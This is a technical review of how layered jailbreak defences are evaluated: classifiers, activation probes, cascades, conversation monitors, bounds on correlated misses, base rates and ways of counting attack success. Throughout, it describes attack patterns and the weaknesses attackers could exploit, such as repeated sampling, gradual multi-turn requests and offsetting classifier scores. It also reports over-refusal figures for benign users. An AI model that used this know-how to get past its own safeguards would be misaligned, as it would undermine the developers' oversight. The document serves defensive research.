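# Evaluating Layered Jailbreak Defences: Attack Success and False Positives on Benign Traffic

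## What layered defences are and what an evaluation must measure

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make a language model give help that its developer has trained or set it to refuse, such as advice on making a biological weapon or code for breaking into a computer system. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse such requests and then add further defences: software that checks what users send and what the model writes, and monitors that follow a whole conversation. Each of these defences is a layer, and combining them is usually called defence in depth.

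Developers stack layers because any single layer fails against some attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement about the safeguards on one of the company's most capable models, states that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that none was best throughout. An attack on a layered system has to get past every layer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of external defences, reflect this in their definition of a successful attack, which requires that the defence let the exchange through and that the model still produce harmful content. A layer can also be useful without preventing an attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that when one layer fails, others may limit the consequences or alert staff. Severe harm usually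 takes more than one answer from the model, so later layers have more chances to catch an attacker who has got past the earlier ones.

Each added check is also another chance to mistakenly block someone asking an ordinary question. An evaluation therefore has to measure how much protection each layer adds and how many ordinary users it blocks.

### The path of one message

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products should never be stored together. The question is harmless, though it touches on toxic gases. Developers choose different sets of defence layers, but messages pass through them in a fairly consistent order.

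An input classifier, usually a small language model trained to sort text, scores the message before the main model processes it. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the classifier blocks the message. Cruder versions compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a string of text is. Perplexity catches attacks that contain machine-made gibberish but, as Wang and colleagues point out, little else. An input classifier receives only the question, so its decision depends on the parent's topic and wording, regardless of what the answer would have been.

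A defence can block a request without refusing it outright. When a classifier for Claude Fable 5 fires, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model. The parent would still get an answer, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count the message as wrongly blocked.

Some systems next apply input modification, which changes the text before it reaches the model. The layer may add a safety instruction, or a string of words that researchers have optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests more often. It works only by influencing how the model responds, and blocks nothing by itself.

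The model's own refusal training acts at this point. The model sees the conversation and can answer, answer in part or decline. OpenAI trains its model against biological misuse separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.) The hope is that an attack that gets past the refusal training will not also get past the classifiers for the same reason.

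An activation probe can check for harmful exchanges while the model is writing. It reads the model's activations, which are the thousands of internal numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not set it off. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that intervene during generation, before the answer is complete.

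An output classifier checks the response alone. An exchange classifier reads the response together with the user's input, because some answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues built one that scores the prompt, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model produces it, so it can stop an answer partway through. In some systems, a second language model revises a doubtful response instead of blocking it.

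Running a good exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the usual solution is a cascade, in which a lighter first check screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive second check instead of blocking them. In Anthropic's cascade, the first check is the probe, and the second combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues tested the cascade in shadow deployment, recording what it would have blocked in live traffic without blocking anything. During December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the full cascade would have blocked 0.05%. The probe worked well as a first check, but it would have been unusable if it had blocked everything it escalated.

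The last layer is the conversation monitor. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe one in which the model receives a short instruction after each response to assess the conversation so far. It reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the reference is another classifier, the figures exclude harmful conversations that both systems miss. A 1% false positive rate would mean 10,000 flags per million benign conversations, which is far too many for a layer that blocks but perhaps workable for one that fills a review queue ranked by priority.

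A monitor of this kind acts after the answer has reached the user, so it cannot improve the result of a test that scores single answers, even if it helps to find and ban an attacker later. OpenAI's automated systems also look for patterns across conversations, because a user can combine individually permissible steps into something harmful.

### The two errors

A layered system can miss an attack, or it can block a benign conversation. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the first error. It is the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves, under a stated number of attempts and a stated test of success. In its basic form, which Luo and Han give, the evaluator takes a set D of harmful goals and makes an attempt at each. A judge (a person, a classifier or a language model) gives each attempt I = 1 if it succeeded and I = 0 if not:

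ASR = (sum of I over all goals in D) / (number of goals in D)

Researchers use several versions of this formula, which differ mainly in how they treat repeated attempts. The false positive rate (FPR) measures the second error, as the share of benign items that the defences block. These items may be messages, conversations or users.

ASR and FPR are meaningful only together. A system that blocks every message has a perfect ASR of zero, but its FPR is 100% because it also blocks every benign message. With all the defences off, the FPR drops to zero, but the ASR rises to whatever the attacker can achieve against the bare model.

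Anthropic came close to the first case when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut biology-related transfers to a weaker model by about 85%. That is a large gain for users, but it isn't an exact measure of the fall in the FPR, because some of the transfers were correct. For missed attacks, the company reports only that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful content, without giving an ASR before and after.

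Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more benign messages. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and calls this zone the safety margin. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags benign coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is not an estimate of the ASR for attacks in general.

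Because anyone can lower the ASR by moving a threshold, a fair test of two classifiers sets their thresholds to give the same FPR. Cunningham and colleagues approximate this by setting several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. This 0.1% is a refusal rate on traffic, the share of all items blocked rightly or wrongly, so it comes close to the FPR only when attacks are rare.

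Deciding what counts as benign is also difficult. For its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses, where "dual use" means that attackers and defenders both want the same help. Scanning publicly accessible systems is a low-risk dual use. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them. A security engineer whose request is blocked would call this a false positive, even though the developer intended it as a safety margin. Because the FPR depends on which requests are labelled benign, an evaluator who does not fix the labels before testing can get almost any FPR.

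OpenAI's results for biology show why an evaluation should report both errors together. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score for safe responses to the most severe prompts rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while the score for not over-refusing benign prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI calls the drop a slight regression. If the scores are read as shares, unsafe responses fell from 5.7% to 0.2% and needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The trade-off may well be worthwhile, but a reader who saw only the safety scores would not know that needless refusals had increased.

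### Kinds of attack

A single-turn attack consists of one message. A multi-turn attack spreads over several, and a gradual attack is a multi-turn attack that moves from harmless requests towards a harmful one. The type of attack used in a test determines which layers the test can evaluate. A classifier that checks only the latest message may find nothing wrong with any step of a gradual attack, whereas a monitor that reads the whole conversation is more likely to detect the attack.

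Luo and Han consider only single-turn attacks by a user who can see only the model's text output. They argue that techniques that work under these restrictions also work when the attacker has more freedom. This argument is reasonable for attacks but does not apply to defences, because a layer that stops single messages may still fail against an attacker who sends twenty.

Attacks are also either static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning developed against the defence under test. OpenAI uses both kinds on GPT-6 Astra. For the static test, attacker models wrote a set of prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that those models should therefore be expected to score lower on this set. Astra's high scores should also be read with caution, because nobody designed the prompts to beat it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training.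 This eases the worry that Astra has merely learnt to resist one attacker's habits, but the prompts are still fixed.

In the adaptive test, attackers probe the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. OpenAI reports the result for a given query budget, which is the number of attempts an attacker is allowed for each goal. With a budget of n, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts. Static tests are still worth running because they are cheap and repeatable and show whether old vulnerabilities have stayed fixed, but they are weak evidence about attackers who can change their approach.

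### What ablation adds

A test of the whole system yields one ASR and one FPR but does not show which layers produced those results. An ablation is an experiment that removes or adds parts of a system to measure what each part contributes.

A layer's value depends on which attacks the other layers already stop. Suppose refusal training alone stops 90 of 100 attacks, and an exchange classifier alone also stops 90. Together they could stop anywhere from 90, if both miss the same ten, to 100, if no attack gets past both. If the full system stops 95, the classifier adds five to the 90 that refusal training stops alone, whereas it would add 90 on an unprotected model. A developer needs to know that the classifier adds five to decide whether this benefit justifies the computing costs and the blocked users. Testing only the full system or only the classifier would not provide that number.

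Published figures often describe only one layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence about refusal training. OpenAI states in its system card that the card's own jailbreak tests run without the production classifiers, so they measure a single layer. How much the classifiers would add depends on which of the remaining 8.5% of attacks they catch.

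Wang and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that an external defence lets through. Comparing it with the ASR helps separate the effect of the external defence from that of the model's own training. But layers can also affect one another. Luo and Han note that an input modifier may change a query in ways that alter how a later classifier behaves, and only an experiment on the combination will reveal this.

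Ablation is just as necessary for false positives. On 250 benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones, Luo and Han found that two recent models without added defences rejected none. With three recommended combinations of layers, the false positive rate was between 1.2% and 8% (3 to 20 prompts), and the added layers account for all of those rejections. The rate on everyday traffic would presumably be lower, since few people write prompts that so closely resemble dangerous ones.

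### Kinds of evidence

Probability theory shows how much protection a stack of layers could provide if the layers failed independently, and how much of it is lost when they fail together. Measurement studies examine how many attempts an attacker gets and how often the judge is wrong. Measuring the effect on ordinary users requires tests on both everyday conversations and harmless requests that look suspicious. Controlled ablations measure how much particular layers contribute, so far mostly against single-turn attacks, and multi-turn tests check whether those contributions hold in longer conversations. Human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system over many hours, comes closest to simulating a determined adversary, but it is expensive and hard to repeat. Live traffic shows how often a defence interrupts real users, which red-teaming cannot, but it seldom reveals how many attacks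 went unnoticed.

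## What probability theory says about stacking defences

Most layered systems block a message when any one layer objects, so an attack gets through only if every layer misses it. Take a system in which the input classifier misses 10% of attacks, the model's refusal training misses 20% and an exchange classifier misses 10%. Suppose the three fail independently, meaning that an attack which has got past one layer is no likelier than any other attack to get past the next. The whole system then misses

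0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002

or 0.2% of attacks. This multiplication is the usual reason for expecting so much from layers, although few who recommend them work it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which does, complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The answer depends almost entirely on whether the layers really are independent.

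### Bounds on misses and false positives

Without independence, the separate miss rates fix only a range. An attack that gets past every layer has also got past the best one, so the system cannot miss more than its best layer misses alone. In the example that ceiling is 10%, and the system reaches it if every attack that the input classifier misses also gets past the other two layers. At the other extreme, no attack gets past all three and the system misses nothing. For n layers with miss rates m1 to mn:

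max(0, m1 + ... + mn − (n − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(m1, ..., mn)

The lower bound on the combined miss rate is zero unless the layers are very weak. For example, three layers that each miss 80% of attacks must together let through at least 40%. A stronger set of three layers could together miss 0.2% of attacks or 10%, and testing each layer alone would not show which.

False positives behave differently, because a benign message gets through only if no layer blocks it. If the layers have false positive rates f1 to fn, then:

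max(f1, ..., fn) ≤ joint FPR ≤ min(1, f1 + ... + fn)

Suppose three layers have false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 0.5% on benign messages. The joint rate is 1% if the layers overlap as much as possible in the messages they block, and 2% if they never block the same one. Independence gives 1.99%, which is practically the worst case, because unrelated rare events hardly ever coincide. Assuming independence therefore makes layers look very good at stopping attacks, but also puts their joint false positive rate close to its maximum. In this example, adding the false positive rates gives an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two at most, while multiplying the miss rates could give one that is wrong by a factor of fifty.

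### The conditional miss rate

A system's place in that range depends on the conditional miss rate, which is the share of attacks that a layer misses among those that the earlier layers have already missed. Let c2 be this rate for the refusal training, counted over attacks that got past the input classifier, and c3 the rate for the exchange classifier, counted over attacks that got past both. Then

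joint miss rate = m1 × c2 × c3

whether or not the layers are independent. If the refusal training misses 20% of what the input classifier let through, the two together miss 2% of attacks. If it misses 80% of them, they miss 8%. Its standalone miss rate could be 20% in both cases.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the benefit of adding a second layer as m1 × (1 − c2). This is positive whenever the second layer stops anything that the first lets through, so correlated failure shrinks the benefit without necessarily removing it. They also give the joint miss rate in terms of the correlation ρ between the two layers' misses:

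joint miss rate = m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

If two layers miss 10% and 20% of attacks, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 8%. That correlation is high for these layers, because their unequal miss rates limit it to at most 0.67. The conditional miss rate is easier to interpret because it is always the share of attacks missed by one layer that the other also misses.

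When the same classifier checks both the prompt and the response, the second check can miss nearly all the attacks that the first one missed. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran several safety classifiers on prompts alone and then on prompts and responses. On the small open model ChatGLM3-6B, Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 67.6% of jailbreak attempts from the prompt and 72.0% when it could also flag the response. The second check therefore missed 86% of the 32.4% that the first had missed. OpenAI's moderation classifier went from 39.5% to 39.6%, a conditional miss rate above 99%. Some of these repeated misses may have been harmless, since a model that refuses an attack gives an output check nothing to flag. The smallest differences also mean little. On GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama Guard's detection rate fell from 69.4% to 69.1% when the second check was added, which could not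 happen if both figures came from the same verdicts on the prompts.

### Why layers fail together

Engineers met this problem decades ago in safety-critical software. They ran several separately written versions of a program, hoping that a bug in one would not appear in the others. If two versions each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed this work in *Modeling software design diversity* and reported that the independence assumption does not hold. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied the same models to computer security in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, and they call claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". In the software experiments, failures correlated quite strongly even between separately developed versions, but several versions were still much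 more reliable than one.

Keeping the developers apart is not enough because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini describe this with a difficulty function. For each possible attack x, let θA(x) be the probability that layer A misses it and θB(x) the probability that layer B does. Assume that on any given attack the two layers fail independently. Averaged over all attacks, they still do not:

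P(both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

QA and QB are the layers' overall miss rates. The last term is the covariance, which is positive when attacks that are hard for A to catch also tend to be hard for B.

The effect can be large. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each layer misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 82% of them. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, and multiplying those rates gives a 1% miss rate for the pair. The pair actually misses 6.8%, almost all of them hard attacks, even though the layers share no code, training data or bugs.

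Covariance can also be negative, and then the layers together miss fewer attacks than independent layers would. Suppose instead that attacks come in two equally common types. Layer A misses 2% of one type and 18% of the other, and layer B has the opposite weakness. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.36%. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing layers so that each is strongest where the others are weakest. If layers are merely built separately, independence is the best one could hope for.

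Their argument is a reason to measure miss rates separately for each type of attack. For each type, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the better layer's miss rate on that type. Averaging these limits over the two types gives a joint miss rate of at most 2% for the tailored pair, compared with a limit of 10% from the overall rates alone. For the easy and hard attacks, the limit is still 10%, because neither layer is better than the other on either type.

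Averaging over attack types also requires knowing how common each type is. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control this, and Alotaibi and Ahmed consider it the reason the analogy with unreliable software fails. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard to catch will send only those. The pair of layers that missed 6.8% of the mixture would then miss 67%, even though neither layer had changed.

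The difficulty of the request seems to account for much of the correlation between jailbreak defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, and attacked each with prompts optimised against it. They then compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded against each layer. The average correlation between layers was 0.585, excluding a classifier that blocked nearly everything. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a similar correlation of 0.62. Once the researchers allowed for how easily each request succeeded without any defence, 71% of the association between layers disappeared. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the figure was only 34%, so the share varies between models. Each layer also faced different prompts, so these results apply to harmful requests rather than individual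 messages.

Classifiers may also share gaps because developers often fine-tune them from their own language models on overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are of similar size. More accurate models also agree more on their errors, so the two best classifiers on a leaderboard may be a poor combination.

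Defences bought from different companies may still fail on the same inputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping web data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as reasons. The correlations probably exaggerate the models' similarity, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no training data.

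*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. It tests checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in text, and the others were language models asked for a verdict. On 560 actions that the checks should have stopped, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the models missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their miss rates. For two language models that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation gives 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%, because each missed about half of what the other missed. A model from another vendor, DeepSeek, was about as correlated with the rest as they were with one another.

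The study clearly shows that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra package of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but when Yang added the improved rules to any three of the language models, the combination caught nothing that it had not caught with the old rules. The study does not establish that every system needs a list of rules. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in one set, mostly on cloud systems that they did not cover. A layer that misses half of everything still lets through about half of what its partner misses, even when their misses are independent. On a set of risky commands from another research team, the rules and the models were no longer close to independent, and nobody adapted the actions in the study to evade the checks.

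### When layers change one another

The bounds above assume that each layer gives the same verdict in the full system as it does alone. This is reasonable for classifiers that read the same text, but a layer that rewrites the prompt or changes how the model responds can alter the verdicts of the layers after it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a large effect of this kind on 100 benign prompts. When they tested each layer separately, the strictest refused 39% of the prompts, and 60% were refused by at least one layer. If the full system had refused exactly the prompts that at least one layer refused alone, its refusal rate would also have been 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no layer refused alone, which is more than even the 81% expected if the layers refused prompts independently.

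The same comparison for attacks covered six layers, leaving out the strong classifier. When tested separately, all six layers failed on the same 47% of harmful requests. The assembled system failed on 57%, which was still better than the 65% for the best single layer. Part of the gap between 47% and 57% could come from the attacker's search, which can settle on a different prompt when it faces all the layers at once. Whatever the cause, the estimate based on separate tests was too optimistic about both attacks and refusals.

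### Three rules for combining layers

A developer can block a request when any layer flags it, only when all of them do, or based on a single score that combines the layers' scores. The rules compare as follows for the three layers in the opening example.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Benign messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer blocks | 0% to 10% (0.2% if independent) | 1% to 2% (1.99% if independent) |
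| All layers must agree | 20% to 40% (35.2% if independent) | 0% to 0.5% (0.000025% if independent) |
| Weighted average of scores | Depends on the joint distribution of scores and the threshold | Depends on the joint distribution of scores and the threshold |

Requiring all three layers to flag a message before the system acts, rather than any one of them, reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. An attacker needs to get past only one layer, so the system misses at least as many attacks as its worst layer does, while a benign message is affected only if all three flag it. This makes the rule a poor choice for stopping dangerous answers, though it may suit a decision such as closing an account.

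A weighted average of classifier scores uses information that is lost when each score is reduced to a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose two classifiers give higher scores to more suspicious messages. The any-layer rule blocks a message when either score exceeds 4, and the averaging rule blocks it when the mean exceeds 2.5. An attack that scores 3 on both classifiers gets past the any-layer rule, but the averaging rule blocks it. The averaging rule also allows a benign message that scores 4.5 on one classifier and −2 on the other, which the any-layer rule would block. However, averaging allows an attack that scores 5 and −3, because the mean is only 1, while the any-layer rule blocks it. An attacker who can get a very low score from one classifier may therefore offset a high score from the other.

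Cunningham and colleagues average two scores in the second stage of their cascade, weighting the activation probe's at 0.55 and the separate classifier's at 0.45. Averaging helps most when the scores carry different information, and they found that a probe and a classifier differed more in this way than two classifiers did. Refusal training produces no such score, so it has to remain a separate layer however the developer combines the classifiers.

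A fair comparison of rules also needs matched false positive rates, and it is easy to set the any-layer rule's thresholds too strictly. Suppose a developer wants a joint FPR of at most 1% from three classifiers and, not knowing how much they overlap, allows each a third of a percent. If all three block the same benign messages, the joint rate is only a third of a percent, so two thirds of the allowance goes unused and the thresholds are stricter than they need to be. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead puts the scores on a common scale, takes the highest for each message and sets one threshold on benign data. This is still an any-layer rule, but it uses the whole allowance. The paper also compares this method with learned combinations and finds that learning helps unless one signal already does most of the detecting, in which case it hurts.

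### How a cascade changes the arithmetic

The first check in a cascade can only escalate an exchange to the second, so the cascade blocks it only if both checks flag it. A cascade is therefore a version of the all-must-agree rule.

Suppose the first check misses 2% of attacks and flags 5% of benign exchanges, while the second, if run on everything, would miss 10% and flag 0.1%. If either check could block an exchange, the pair would miss at most 2% of attacks but refuse at least 5% of benign exchanges, which is too many for a commercial service. In a cascade, where the second check runs only on what the first flags and makes the final decision, the pair would refuse at most 0.1% of benign exchanges and miss between 10% and 12% of attacks. The first check's false alarms would use extra computing and add a short delay, but would not cause refusals on their own.

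Correlated misses lower a cascade's overall miss rate, although they raise it under the any-layer rule. The cascade misses only 10% of attacks if the second check would also have missed everything that the first one missed, but 12% if their misses never overlap. The first check should therefore have a low threshold, since the second check never receives an attack that the first one fails to escalate. Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that the first check flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming.

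If checking one exchange costs k1 at the first stage and k2 at the second, and the first stage escalates a share e of traffic, the average cost is

k1 + e × k2

In an earlier cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second, used about a third of the compute, and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that. Escalating less would have saved little, so any large further saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute. Their later system uses an activation probe as that first stage. On live traffic, fewer than 1% of the exchanges the probe escalated would have ended in a refusal.

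### How many flags are real attacks

An FPR of 0.05% sounds negligible, but attacks may be rarer still. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, and the system detects 95% of attacks. A million exchanges then contain 100 attacks, of which it flags 95. It also flags about 500 of the 999,900 benign exchanges. Only 95 of the 595 flags, or 16%, are real attacks. With a for the share of exchanges that are attacks, d for the detection rate and f for the FPR, Bayes' theorem gives:

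share of flags that are attacks = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 17%, whereas halving the FPR would raise it to about 28%. Overlooking how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through the problem for a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms long before the rate got that high.

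Test sets usually hide the problem because their proportion of attacks is far too high. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised AI agents. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal behaviour, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies. One of the paper's own detectors scored a random attack higher than a random benign session about 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. With the attack rate held constant, changing the proportion of benign sessions that resembled attacks moved that figure between 3.9% and 11.7%.

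The harm from a low share of correct flags depends on what happens after a flag. In the example, 84% of blocked exchanges are benign, but 99.95% of benign exchanges go through, so most users would never notice. If each flag led to a ban, about five of every six bans would fall on innocent people. The system's refusal rate on all traffic is 0.0595%, about a fifth higher than its FPR of 0.05%.

Low base rates affect the last layer added most, because earlier layers have already stopped most attacks. Suppose a new classifier catches three of the five attacks that the system still misses per million exchanges, but also blocks another 0.05% of benign exchanges, or about 500. Only 0.6% of its additional flags are correct, even though its conditional miss rate of 40% looks good in isolation. A developer might still want the classifier if those three attacks could lead to mass casualties, but probably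 not if they could lead only to minor harms such as rude poems.

### Finding the correlations

All of these formulas need conditional miss rates or correlations as inputs, and these have to be measured by testing. This is difficult because good systems produce very few joint misses. If three layers all miss the same 0.2% of attacks, a test with 1,000 attacks will yield about two joint misses, too few to measure the rate precisely. In Yang's study, no action in one set of 129 dangerous actions got past both the rules and the language model, whichever language model was paired with them. But a true joint miss rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no misses in 129 independent trials about one time in twenty.

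A layer's miss rate can also change with the attack method. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the strong classifier missed 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from a second, which had about a thirtieth of the search budget. The second method did much worse than the first against every other layer. An evaluator who ran only the first method would have underestimated the classifier's miss rate against the second by a factor of six, and no formula for combining layers could have corrected the error.

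## How attack success is counted and judged

Any estimate of what a layer contributes starts from an attack success rate, but two evaluators can report very different rates for the same attack on the same system if they count repeated attempts differently, use different lists of harmful goals or rely on different judges. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to a language model that graded the answers, a larger difference than most defences make to the success rate. Of the 50 final answers the researchers reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

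### Versions of the attack success rate

Suppose an evaluator tests four harmful goals with three attempts at each. Goal A succeeds every time, goal B only on attempt 2, goal C only on attempt 3, and goal D never. These twelve results give success rates from 25% to 75%, depending on how the evaluator counts success. For n goals with K attempts at each, let s(i, j) be 1 if attempt j at goal i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let q(i) be the number of queries the attacker needs before goal i succeeds.

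| Version of ASR | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per goal | (1/n) × sum over i of s(i, 1) | 25% |
| Average over attempts | (1/nK) × sum over i and j of s(i, j) | 42% |
| Any of N attempts (here 3) | (1/n) × sum over i of [max over j of s(i, j)] | 75% |
| Any of several variants, if each attempt used a different wording | (1/n) × sum over i of [max over variants v of s(i, v)] | 75% |
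| Best single variant | max over v of [(1/n) × sum over i of s(i, v)] | 50% |
| Within a query budget of B (here 2) | (1/n) × number of goals with q(i) ≤ B | 50% |
| All K attempts | (1/n) × sum over i of [min over j of s(i, j)] | 25% |

The one-attempt rate and the average over several attempts estimate the same quantity if the attempts are interchangeable, but the average is less noisy. Counting success in any of N attempts is appropriate when an attacker needs only one good answer and can automate the attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this measure with success in all attempts, which measures how reliable an attack is. A low all-attempts rate gives a developer little reassurance, because an attacker can discard the failures.

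When an attack has several variants, its success rate depends on whether the attacker may use a different variant for each goal or must use one for all of them. Researchers have called both versions "Top-1". The success rate of the best single variant comes closer to measuring a universal jailbreak, but it is inflated if that variant is chosen on the same goals used to calculate the reported rate, since some variant will have done well by luck.

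A query budget also applies to attackers who learn from each reply and stop when they succeed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks with equal budgets may not take equal effort, because some also run other models to write or score their prompts. Evaluators may score a multi-turn attack by the whole conversation, which counts as one success if the attack succeeds at any point. Human red-teamers often have no fixed list of goals, so evaluators may report their results as discoveries per thousand queries.

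### What repetition does

If each attempt at a goal has an independent chance p of succeeding, then

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392, although the attack is no better than before.

Applying this formula to an average ASR can give a badly wrong result, because some goals are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on one system succeed 1% of the time on every goal, while attacks on another always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the rest. Both systems have a one-attempt ASR of 1%. After 392 attempts per goal, the first system's ASR is 98% and the second's is still 1%.

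Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Fitting it to n attempts per goal gives a parameter α, which is small when many goals have almost no chance of success. They then predict the ASR for a larger number of attempts N:

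ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 84% will succeed within 1,000. Such predictions missed the measured rate by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and goals. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to an attacker who adapts.

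Even the ranking of attacks can depend on N, the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack based on small random changes to the text had a lower ASR than a rival method after one attempt but a higher ASR after 15. A developer who ranked the two by one-attempt ASR would have put them in the wrong order for an attacker who makes 15 attempts.

Repeating a prompt unchanged tests refusal training and checks of the output, but hardly tests the input classifier. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. An input classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so resending a blocked message achieves nothing. The number of attempts allowed should also be realistic for the service, since a monitor may get an account banned long before its 392nd attempt.

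### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of ASRs do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, the estimand, and set two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its estimand.

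To define an estimand, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the result should apply to, and what the attacker can do. The judge is only a stand-in for the definition of success, and the list of test goals is only a stand-in for the population. Two tests that use the same judge, goals and model can still be incomparable, for instance if the judge makes more mistakes on one attack's outputs than on the other's.

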